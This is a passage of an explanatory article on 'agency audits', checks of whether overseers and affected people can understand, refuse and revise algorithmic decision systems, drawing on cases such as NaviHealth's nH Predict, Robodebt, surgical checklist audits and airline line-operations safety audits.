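# Agency audits: checking whether people can understand, refuse and revise the systems they work with and live under

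## What an agency audit checks

An agency audit is a structured check of whether named groups of people can, in practice, understand a system, refuse what it produces and get it changed. These systems make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a welfare benefit, a place at university or another week in a nursing home. The audit covers both the people who work with a system and those who live under its decisions. The name "agency audit" is not yet standard. The method combines techniques from older fields: research on human oversight of AI, social science, safety engineering, financial auditing and public inquiries.

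### A case manager and her target

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, worked as a case manager at NaviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for American health insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, owns it. NaviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of rehabilitation each patient would need, based on a comparison with a database of 6 million earlier patients. Lynch gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer then made the final decision.

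Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing a performance target for case managers. In 2023, case managers had to keep their patients' total length of stay within 1% of the algorithm's projection. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay at most 101 days in total. The margin had been 3% the year before.

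Lynch was formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm, but she and two other former case managers told Ross and Herman that the company turned down most of the requests for longer stays that they dared to make. One of Lynch's patients, aged 78, could not yet climb the stairs in his home when his projected discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. NaviHealth fired Lynch in the spring of 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target.

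UnitedHealth disputes this account, saying that NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff an incentive to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's coverage criteria. The estate of Gene B. Lokken sued the company over the algorithm in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has since survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information.

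### The system and the audit

An agency audit examines the whole socio-technical system, the term researchers use for technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisation through which it works. An audit of nH Predict would include the performance targets, because an auditor who examined only the code would miss most of what constrained Lynch. Several former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm itself was helpful and that the problem was how managers applied it.

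Such a system includes human oversight, in which assigned people monitor an automated system and intervene when needed. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check, approve or stop the system's outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the layer where the task gets done from the layer where people watch over it, each with its own staff, tools and organisation. Oversight also happens at several speeds. In a hospital, the overseers may include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer who notices over many patients that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer who enforces the hospital's legal duties. An audit that looked only at the radiologist would miss the people who can change the model.

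An affected person is someone the system helps to make decisions about. The provider is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. NaviHealth was both, since it maintained the algorithm and its own case managers ran it.

All audits, whether of company accounts or algorithms, share some basic parts. The criterion is the standard the auditor uses to judge. The evidence is what the auditor gathers to compare with that standard, and the finding is the conclusion drawn from the comparison. Independence means that the auditor has no stake in the result and does not answer to the people whose work is being audited. For Lynch's job, the criterion might be that a case manager can press for more days for a patient who needs them, have a reviewer consider the request on its merits, and keep her job. The evidence would include the target document, the record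 of requests and their outcomes, and interviews with staff. An auditor who reported to the managers responsible for the target would not be independent.

"Audit" here means a structured institutional check, which need not be statistical. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses the word in the same broad way. Readers who know AI audits mainly as statistical exercises, such as comparing error rates between ethnic groups, may find this use loose.

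### Understanding, refusal and revision

Understanding means knowing enough about a system's purpose, limits and reasons to judge a particular output. In Yao's example, a patient can ask why a recommendation fits their case without being able to train a diagnostic model. How much a person needs to know depends on their role. An overseer needs to know where the system tends to go wrong. An affected person needs reasons they can check against their own circumstances and use in an appeal. The organisation needs someone who can explain why the rule is framed as it is. In the NaviHealth case, the affected people seem to have had very little of this understanding. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that her clients never received the algorithm's report and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it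 routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

People can refuse a system if they can reject its output, stop it or opt out of it without a penalty so severe that they have no real choice. Overseers usually refuse through an override, a recorded human decision that differs from the system's output. Affected people refuse by opting out, for instance by asking for a person to handle their case from the start. An organisation can also refuse by switching a system off or not buying it.

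Revision means being able to get a decision, rule, threshold, model or workflow changed. For an affected person this mostly means a successful appeal. For an overseer it might mean getting a threshold changed after reporting the same mistake several times. Organisations revise by retraining a model or rewriting a procedure, although a deployer that rents its model from a provider may be unable to retrain it.

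Yao treats refusal and revision as a pair, arguing that refusal preserves a person's agency only if it can lead to change. Suppose a caseworker overrides the same faulty benefit calculation forty times a month. Her refusals help those forty claimants, but if nobody will correct the calculation, she will have to keep overriding it, and a claimant whose file goes to a less careful colleague will lose out.

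No one needs to hold all of these powers alone, since modern life depends on specialists. Yao's standard is that affected people, intermediaries (teachers, clinicians, caseworkers, lawyers) and wider communities together keep enough capacity for someone to connect a complaint to a reason and a remedy. The danger is that everyone involved assumes someone else still understands the work. An agency audit therefore has to name its groups, because the finding that "people can challenge the system" isn't usable until it specifies which people.

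### Powers on paper and powers in use

A manual, contract or statute can give someone a power that has no effect in practice. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but does not affect what the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to let a person influence a system. Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

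In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. An auditor who read only an organisation chart would have found an oversight body without learning that it lacked this power.

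Other powers work but are too risky or burdensome to use. The EDPS notes that overseers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues add that having to file a report after every override can also deter them. For affected people, Yao lists delay, worse service, suspicion and practical exclusion as penalties that turn an opt-out into a formality. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a right of appeal when her insurer stopped paying for her nursing home on the 17th day, following an nH Predict estimate of 16.6 days. She won, but Ross and Herman report that it took more than a year for a federal judge to rule, and that in the meantime she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

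Lynch's position had both failings, because her requests rarely worked and making them put her job at risk. The two failings need different fixes. Removing the target would have made it safer for her to ask for more days, but would not have made the physician reviewers more likely to agree.

It is harder to tell an unpleasant option from one that isn't real. Sterz and colleagues insist on the difference. A worker who could halt a production line for no good reason has a real option, though an unattractive one. Some burden on people who override a system is also reasonable, since overrides affect others. An auditor therefore has to decide before looking at the evidence how much delay, extra work or career risk is too much, and write that into the criterion, because otherwise almost any arrangement can pass.

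### Where the three powers come from

The test of understanding, refusal and revision condenses several lists that scholars and lawmakers drew up for different purposes. No single source sets it out.

The closest is Yao's, which names five capacities that people and institutions need in order to hand work to AI and still answer for it. End-setting is the capacity to state and revise the goals a system serves. Reason-giving connects an output to considerations that others can inspect. Contestability gives affected people a real way to challenge a decision and the standing to use it. Refusal/revision is the capacity to say no and rebuild. Participation maintains the shared practices, such as case conferences and public hearings, in which people learn to do all this. Yao's argument is philosophical. Yao deliberately grants that the AI carries out every specified task flawlessly, then considers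 what people would still need.

Sterz and colleagues start instead from the overseer, and from the aim of reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which boredom or lack of sleep can undermine;
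- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

A third source is official policy. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and many of these give people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of them defines the word precisely. Green finds three components of meaningful involvement in these seven policies. The overseer must be competent and authorized to disagree with the algorithm,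 understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

The best-known legal text is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its fourth paragraph requires providers to supply a system so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", (a) understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation, (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when it is wrong, (c) interpret the output correctly, (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and (e) intervene or safely halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an assessor could check these requirements with a checklist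 or by testing real overseers.

The lists overlap a good deal, though the fit is loose in places:

| Power | Yao | Sterz and colleagues | Green: "meaningful" oversight | AI Act, Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reason-giving | Epistemic access | Understanding the algorithm; weighing all relevant information | (a) capacities and limits; (b) automation bias; (c) interpreting outputs |
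| Refusal | Refusal | Causal power over an output or a running system; self-control | Competence and authority to disagree | (d) not using or overriding; (e) stopping |
| Revision | Revision; contestability; end-setting | Causal power over the system's design or settings | No separate component | (d) in part: reversing a single output |
| None of the three | Participation | Fitting intentions | – | – |

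The revision row has the least in it. Article 14(4) lets an overseer reverse a single output, but none of its five items mentions changing the rule, threshold or model that produced it. The paragraph also covers only overseers, so it doesn't directly help someone who loses a benefit. An agency audit that used Article 14(4) as its only criterion would leave out the affected people and most of what revision involves.

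An agency audit checks whether people can understand, refuse and revise a system, but not whether they have fitting intentions, so it cannot show that their oversight is good. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may understand the system perfectly well and refuse its outputs with ease, but the oversight is still bad.

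### Necessary steps and supervisors

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two oversight roles by what happens if the human does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, the human is a necessary step in it, or a "gate". If the decision goes ahead anyway, the human is a supervisor who may intervene, or a "switch". A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become. An older scale of automation levels puts the two roles just one step apart: at one level the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. Baum and Laux consider this a change in the kind of role the human has, rather than one more increment of automation.

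One person can hold both roles. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency, it brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver could influence the braking only by adjusting the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

An overseer can supervise a system while it runs, afterwards or in advance. Intervening before an output takes effect is refusal, and it is the only way to alter the decision at hand. Reviewing last week's logs or setting limits for next week is revision, because it changes later decisions.

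A person can be necessary to a process without having power over its result. NaviHealth needed case managers to assemble the files and run the algorithm, and a physician reviewer to make the final decision. Lynch was necessary to decisions she could hardly influence. Baum and Laux argue more generally that position has to come with capacity, information and authority. For the same reason, laws against "solely" automated decisions protect people less than they appear to. Green observes that an agency can satisfy the letter of such a law by adding someone who approves everything.

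A gate fails when approval becomes automatic, while a switch fails when nobody is watching or there is too little time to act. A switch's failure is harder to see from the records, because a month without interventions looks the same whether or not the overseer was paying attention. The auditor needs to know whether the overseer would have stepped in if an output had been wrong. Records of ordinary operation seldom show this, which is one reason to test overseers with deliberate mistakes.

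### Reduced harm or retained powers

There is a dispute about which criterion to use. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. An agency audit checks whether people have kept the powers to understand, refuse and revise. The two criteria will often give the same verdict, because people who cannot understand or stop a system are badly placed to prevent the harm it does. Gaube and colleagues also warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Sterz and colleagues fall between the two, since they aim to reduce risk but test what the overseer can do, know, control and intend.

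Yao sketches a case in which the harm criterion and an agency audit would give different results. A public agency's system classifies benefit claims correctly, but the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule behind the classifications. Judged by wrongful denials, the system does well because it makes none, but it would fail an agency audit. A defender of the harm criterion could reply that the lack of any recourse is itself a harm to fundamental rights. That would narrow the gap, but only by making the harm criterion cover the same powers that an agency audit checks.

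Yao gives two reasons to care about the powers even here. A decision can be accurate and still lack legitimacy with the people it binds. People also get fewer chances to practise questioning a system while it works well, and the loss shows only when someone has to contest or repair a decision and finds that nobody remembers how. In practice, it is also often easier to establish whether a claimant can get a reason and a second decision than to measure harm. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so an auditor may have no agreed benchmark for counting unfair outcomes.

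The verdicts can also differ in the other direction, and this is the more serious problem for agency audits. In several American jurisdictions, judges deciding on release before trial see an algorithm's estimate of the risk a defendant poses and may reject its advice. They regularly do, and the outcomes are worse as a result. According to the studies that Green reviews, judges frequently override recommendations to release, which has inflated detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

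Green concludes from this and similar research that people are mostly bad at telling when to override an algorithm, so requiring human oversight does not reliably protect anyone. There are exceptions, such as the staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But Green also argues that oversight requirements do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff. An agency audit would add to that harm if it gave a court the top rating because its judges can override the algorithm's score.

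Yao anticipates the objection and replies that the argument does not treat human involvement as valuable in itself. People may judge badly because they are prejudiced, corrupt, tired or ill-informed, and AI can increase people's agency, for example by translating for them or supporting disabled users. On this view, the powers to understand, refuse and revise become urgent only when three conditions hold together: the system handles something consequential, others treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgment, and the people affected need a route to reasons, refusal or revision. Plenty of routine automation does not meet all three conditions and can go ahead without an agency audit.

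This only partly answers Green. It explains why the powers might matter, but it is a conceptual argument without measurements, and it gives no reason to think that the judges should go on overriding as they do. A stronger reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns only one power, an overseer's refusal of a single output at the moment of decision. It is weaker evidence against understanding, or against revision by the public. Green's own remedy is a form of public revision. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Green is less hopeful about individual appeals, which can take a long time and put the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

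Auditors therefore have good reason to report each power separately for each group, and to keep their findings separate from any claim that the system is safe. In the courts that Green describes, they would record that judges can refuse a score, examine separately whether defendants can find out what their score is based on and contest the score, and report the detention figures alongside both.

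## Reviewing documents and comparing them with observed work

An agency audit starts with documents, because they are easy to collect and set out the powers that an organisation claims people have. The auditor then watches people work to see whether they have those powers in practice.

### What to request

Agency audits have no standard list of documents to request. The list below is organized by the three powers, and much of its first row comes from the EDPS's advice on training overseers.

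| Power | Documents to request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Training material and attendance records; the provider's account of the system's purpose, limits and test results; letters giving affected people reasons | Examples of wrong outputs; which errors matter most; reasons that people could check against their own case |
| Refusal | Job descriptions; written delegations of authority; software permissions for each role; review quotas and performance targets; stop procedures; opt-out forms | Who may override or stop the system, whom they must ask first, how long they have, and what happens to them afterwards |
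| Revision | Contracts with the provider; change procedures and change logs; appeal procedures; minutes of meetings that approve changes | Who may change a threshold, rule or model, how quickly and at what cost; who can ask for a change, and whether anyone has to reply |

The EDPS recommends that training include a sample of cases the system got wrong, since research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Overseers should also learn how to take back control and which errors to watch for most closely. A missed breast cancer, for example, may be fatal, which makes it far more serious than a wrongly blocked bank payment. If the training slides explain how to log in and read a score but contain no example of a wrong score, the auditor can already report that omission.

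Auditors need to request quotas and targets separately, because an organisation may not see them as related to oversight. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The EDPS reports that many staff processed them without a proper review, partly because internal policies and targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. An auditor who had asked only for the review procedure would have seen no sign that this safeguard wasn't working.

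### How to read the documents

The auditor should trace each claimed power to a named person, a permission in the software and time in the working day. Suppose a benefits office's manual gives caseworkers the right to override an eligibility score. The auditor asks which caseworkers hold that right this month and checks whether their accounts have an override button or only their team leader's does. The auditor also checks whether caseworkers have time to use it. If the office expects 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, each case gets five minutes. A caseworker who has to read a 40-page file before disagreeing with the score can't disagree very often.

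A power can pass the first check and fail the others. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A job description would have shown only the formal authority. To find the obstacles to using it, an auditor would have needed caseload figures, training records and the local managers' instructions.

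Auditors need to check the dates on documents because systems often change faster than the paperwork. The training material may describe a version of the model the provider has since replaced, or the stop procedure may name a manager who left last year. NaviHealth tightened its length-of-stay target from one year to the next, so an auditor with the older document would have underestimated the pressure on Lynch.

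It also helps to follow one decision all the way through, since a list of safeguards can hide gaps between them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, do this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as editing files or changing a booking, without a person approving each step. They trace a single act through seven stages:

- permission: who authorised the act, and how far the authority went;
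- action: what the agent changed;
- trace: the record that would let someone reconstruct the act;
- checkpoint: a chance to intervene before the act takes effect;
- validation: a check that is sufficiently independent of the agent;
- recovery: a way to undo, repair or compensate for the effects;
- contestation: a way for a user or affected person to challenge the act and get a review.

A system can have safeguards at every stage and still fail a particular person. For example, it may ask for confirmation before deleting a file but not before sending a message, or it may be able to restore a deleted file but not unsend a message.

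Shi and DiFranzo have strict rules for giving credit, which auditors of other systems could adopt. They give only partial credit for a general statement that a human is "in the loop" unless it is clear when that person steps in and for which actions. They do not count retrying a failed task as recovery. They do not count a feedback form as a full route to contestation unless someone has documented how a complaint leads to a review.

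When a document is missing, the auditor should write down whom they asked, when, and what answer they got. The organisation may have no such document, may not have looked very hard, or may rely on an unwritten practice, and each possibility calls for a different next step.

### Records made at the time and accounts written later

A caseworker who emails her manager for permission to override a score doesn't yet know how the case will turn out, and probably isn't thinking about an audit. If she describes the same decision six months later in reply to a complaint, she knows the outcome and has a reason to defend herself. The auditor should therefore note who wrote each document, when and why, and keep working records separate from later explanations.

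The NaviHealth dispute includes both kinds. NaviHealth set its length-of-stay target in internal documents meant for running the work, while UnitedHealth was responding to criticism when it said staff had no incentive to deny care. That statement could still be true, and an auditor would look for working records to support it, such as appraisals in which managers disregarded the target.

A record made on the day can also be wrong, especially when people have to complete it before they can continue working. If an overseer must tick a form before the next case appears, the tick shows only that the overseer ticked the form, so the auditor needs other evidence to establish whether a review took place.

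### What providers and developers leave out

Deployers often depend on the provider for information about a system's limits. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, asks providers to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data it uses and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them.

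Providers were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One provider wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some providers answered the performance question with selling points, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report.

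The interviews suggest why. Providers told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom-of-information law and reach a competitor. Many also build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. An auditor who can promise confidentiality may overcome the first obstacle, but providers still can't supply information they don't have.

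These gaps also weaken overseers' understanding, because a deployer that has never seen test results can't teach them where the system tends to fail. One provider wrote that it manages bias through a mandatory human review but didn't describe the review. An auditor would want to know who does the review and what information they have. Kuehnert and colleagues advise local governments to use FactSheets to start a conversation with providers, not as the basis for a technical evaluation. Agencies often rely instead on security or management certificates, but these cover an organisation's general practices and not how its model behaves.

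Shi and DiFranzo found a different imbalance when they applied their stages to 63 public artifacts about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes). Traces were clearly visible in 37. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a means of recovery and 1 a way to contest what the agent had done. The last was a paper on designing contestable AI in general and did not describe a working agent. Many more artifacts got partial credit (38 for recovery and 28 for contestability), typically because they mentioned rollback or feedback without explaining what it covered.

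Some of this imbalance is unsurprising, because a research paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe an appeals process. But the 17 other sources had much the same pattern, with 9 clear traces, no clear recovery and 1 clear route to contest an action. The counts are rough, since one person did the coding and the sample favoured sources with plenty of technical detail. They also cover only public material, and developers may have unpublished controls.

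Auditors should not give a system credit for refusal or revision just because it keeps good logs. Developers need traces to find bugs, so they have their own reasons to build and document them. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking, the traveller needs a way to get it back and may never see the trace.

### Recorded and observed surgical checklists

In hospitals, records can be compared unusually directly with the work they describe. Under the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, the surgical team is meant to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and to confirm a list of points aloud. At Copenhagen University Hospital, a nurse ticks off the items in the patient's electronic record. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the ticks for 45 gynaecological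 operations with video and sound recordings of those operations.

On average, staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as done, but the researchers observed only 47%. The gap varied a lot from item to item:

| Checklist item | Recorded as done | Observed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity confirmed before anaesthesia | 87% | 100% |
| Known allergies | 89% | 82% |
| Whether the patient needs preventive antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
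| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Patient correctly positioned | 96% | 0% |

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right point in the operation, so these figures do not mean that staff skipped half of the safety checks. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but had rarely said so. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. Saying things aloud at the right moment is much of the checklist's purpose, since it lets the whole team catch a mistake. The record greatly overstated how often staff did this.

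The study covers one operating room, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere, but other hospitals have had similar trouble. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen, 2021) describes a hospital in Adelaide that raised its use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of improvement. Brown and colleagues warn that a hospital can miss significant safety problems if it only reviews paperwork afterwards, although watching operations in person takes more time and money.

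The Copenhagen records also showed a suspicious pattern. In 31 of the 45 operations, staff had ticked nearly every item, including all eight in the pause before the incision. Real work is rarely so uniform, so an auditor who finds an approval form with every box ticked in every case has good reason to observe the work directly.

### The Line Operations Safety Audit

Airlines have a well-developed method for watching people work. In 1994, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used its new teamwork training on ordinary flights. Simulator sessions and formal checks could not answer this, because pilots knew that someone was assessing them. Delta and researchers at the University of Texas developed an observation method that later became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guide from the American aviation regulator, and Klinect,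 Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, who developed the method, describe how it works:

1. Managers and the pilots' association agree in writing that the airline will not use the observations to discipline anyone. Every pilot gets a letter explaining this at least a month before the audit begins.
2. A steering committee drawn from both sides decides which flights to sample. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations for each fleet of aircraft.
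3. Managers and the association each list acceptable observers, and choose people who appear on both lists. Most are working pilots at the airline, with a few outsiders to notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing. Observers train for two to five days, and compare notes after their first flights.
4. An observer asks the crew's permission to sit in the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on a regularly scheduled flight. If the crew declines, the observer finds another flight and asks no questions. Once on board, the observer interrupts only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger.
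5. The observer records the problems that the crew faced, the errors they made and how they handled both, and writes an account of the flight. This can take three to four hours. The form contains no names, dates or flight numbers.
6. Airline staff and pilots' representatives check the pooled observations against the airline's manuals. They delete any "error" that did not break a written procedure.
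7. The analyst reports patterns for a fleet or the whole airline, never for individuals. Managers and pilots both see the results, and the airline repeats the audit about three years later.

Pooling the observations protects pilots and helps locate the cause of a problem. In the FAA's example, if 5% of crews miss a particular callout, those crews may need attention, but if 50% miss it, the procedure is probably at fault. The same reasoning would work in a benefits office. If one caseworker in twenty approves scores without opening the file, a manager might talk to that caseworker, but if half of them do it, the auditor should look at the quota.

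Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, changed its training and ran another in 2000. Its manager of human factors training reported that 70% fewer landing approaches failed to meet the airline's criteria. There was no comparison airline, so other changes over those four years may have contributed. The method has spread. The trade publication AIN (2018) reported that the LOSA Collaborative, a company the method's founder set up to run these audits, had helped more than 80 operators with nearly 150 projects and 25,000 observations.

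An agency auditor could borrow most of these steps, using respected caseworkers from another office as observers. They would note when the system's output appears, what the caseworker reads before deciding, whether she voices any doubt, and what happens if she does. Disagreements with the system may be so rare that the observers see none in 50 cases and learn little about refusal. They may also see a caseworker wrongly turn down a claim, which puts nobody in immediate danger but could cost the claimant a month's rent. The auditor and the office should agree beforehand how to correct such a decision without exposing the caseworker to punishment.

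### The effect of being watched

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Klinect and colleagues worried about this most when they designed their audit, because pilots who felt threatened might fake a good performance.

Some of the best measurements of how being watched changes people's behavior come from studies of hand washing in hospitals. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared how often staff at a teaching hospital in Taiwan cleaned their hands in front of known observers and in front of students who were secretly keeping count. Across 3,047 pairs of observations, matched by department, occupation, place and time, staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time with known observers and 55% of the time with covert ones.

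The effect was much larger for some groups than for others. Nurses dropped from 84% under open observation to 54% under covert observation, and physicians from 68% to 57%. Nurses looked far more careful than physicians when observed openly, but slightly less careful when observed covertly. An auditor can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every result, and should be wary of ranking groups by how they behave when they know they are being observed.

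Most of the open observers in Taiwan were nurses and most of the covert ones were medical students, so part of the gap might come from who was counting. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* avoids this problem by using sensors in a Brazilian intensive care unit. When people and sensors monitored hand washing at the same time, their results were fairly similar: people recorded a rate of 65% and sensors 71%. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40%.

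Secret observation may not stay secret for long. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an interview study, a member of one hospital's infection prevention staff described a nurse entering a room to warn colleagues that the auditors were outside. Secrecy would also conflict with the purpose of an audit that checks whether people can refuse things.

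*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* recommends other ways to reduce the effect: limiting the length of observation periods, letting staff get used to observers, and comparing the results with automated monitoring. In Copenhagen, the recording system had been running for nearly a year before the checklist study. Wu and colleagues mention indirect measures, such as how much hand rub a ward uses. An office could similarly compare observed days with the decision logs from days when nobody was watching.

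LOSA relies mainly on trust. Klinect and colleagues count many crews declining observation as a reason to suspend the project. They also report that, to their company's knowledge, no airline had disciplined a pilot over anything observed on more than 2,200 flights. The company sells these audits and may not hear about every case, but a pilot deciding whether to act normally would want to know that record.

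The auditor should also consider what staff think the observer wants to see. If caseworkers think the observer values careful review and they still approve scores without opening the file, they probably do so at least as often when unobserved. If they think the observer reports to a manager who dislikes overrides, they may override less than usual, so the auditor would underestimate how freely they can refuse.

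### What documents can establish alone

Documents alone can show that a power is absent. If no caseworker's account has permission to override a score, or the contract lets only the provider change a threshold, the auditor can report that without watching anyone work. The auditor can also report a quota that allows five minutes for a review when the office's own procedure requires fifteen.

A missing document is weaker evidence that people lack a power than an explicit restriction is. In Copenhagen, staff confirmed the patient's identity before anaesthesia in all 45 operations but ticked the box in only 39. Caseworkers may likewise have an informal way to get a faulty rule changed, such as phoning an engineer they know at the provider. The auditor should ask about such arrangements before reporting that a power does not exist, and ask what happens when that engineer leaves.

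Documents seldom show that people can use a power, since an organisation can grant it in writing and then make it impossible to use, as happened to the Polish job advisers. The most convincing exception is a set of records showing that someone used the power successfully. Suppose a caseworker reports in March that a threshold wrongly excludes part-time workers, a committee's minutes from April record a decision to lower it, and the software's change log contains the new value in May. The auditor has good evidence that one caseworker got one threshold changed, but still doesn't know whether a newer colleague, or a claimant with the same complaint, would have got a reply.

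## Interviews and oral examinations of understanding

A caseworker who never overrides a system's scores may agree with all of them, may fear her manager's reaction, or may not know that she is allowed to override them. An auditor can't easily tell which from reading her records or sitting beside her for a day, so the auditor has to interview her. Interviews also reveal events too rare to observe, such as the one time last year when somebody stopped the system. They are weaker evidence of how well people understand a system, because people often overrate their own understanding. An auditor can test understanding with an oral examination, asking people to explain the system or predict what it will do and then checking their answers.

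### Whom to interview and what to promise them

Interviews should start with front-line overseers, and their managers shouldn't answer for them. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering four regions, found that supervisors used generative AI more than other staff (77% against 62%), were more optimistic about it and knew more about the relevant guidelines. Front-line workers used it slightly more than colleagues in other roles but knew less about the guidelines. A manager who assumes that everyone knows the rules as well as she does will overstate what front-line workers understand.

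Managers and engineers can explain who can change a threshold and how often anyone asks for a change. Former employees can speak without risking their jobs, as NaviHealth's former case managers did, although some will have a grievance. Affected people know whether they got a reason for a decision and what happened when they questioned it. The auditor should look for some who never complained, because a list of appellants leaves out everyone who gave up before appealing.

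The auditor should pick names from a full staff list rather than accept volunteers chosen by a manager. Even then, the people who agree to talk will differ from those who don't. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 judges in Pennsylvania about a risk assessment tool and interviewed 15. Some of the others declined because they knew so little about the tool, so her sample probably overstates what judges know. An auditor should record how many people declined and any reasons they gave, and work out how their absence probably biases the result.

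Affected people can also help write the questions. Pruss paid two consultants from a community organisation, one of whom had been in prison, to comment on her interview guide. One consultant worried that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore the circumstances of the person in front of them. Pruss added questions about this, and roughly half the judges shared the concern.

Interviewees need to know who will hear what they say. In a small office, removing names may not protect their identities. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed 13 people at one agency. They described the group's experience only in totals and removed the code numbers from the most sensitive quotations, since a colleague who can link six remarks to "Supervisor 2" may work out who that is. An auditor should also explain beforehand what cannot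 stay confidential, such as evidence that a child is in danger.

Some staff have signed agreements not to discuss their work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that such agreements made software developers at other companies reluctant to take part, and 12 of their 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. An auditor working with an organisation's consent can ask it to waive these agreements in writing for the audit.

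### Asking about events

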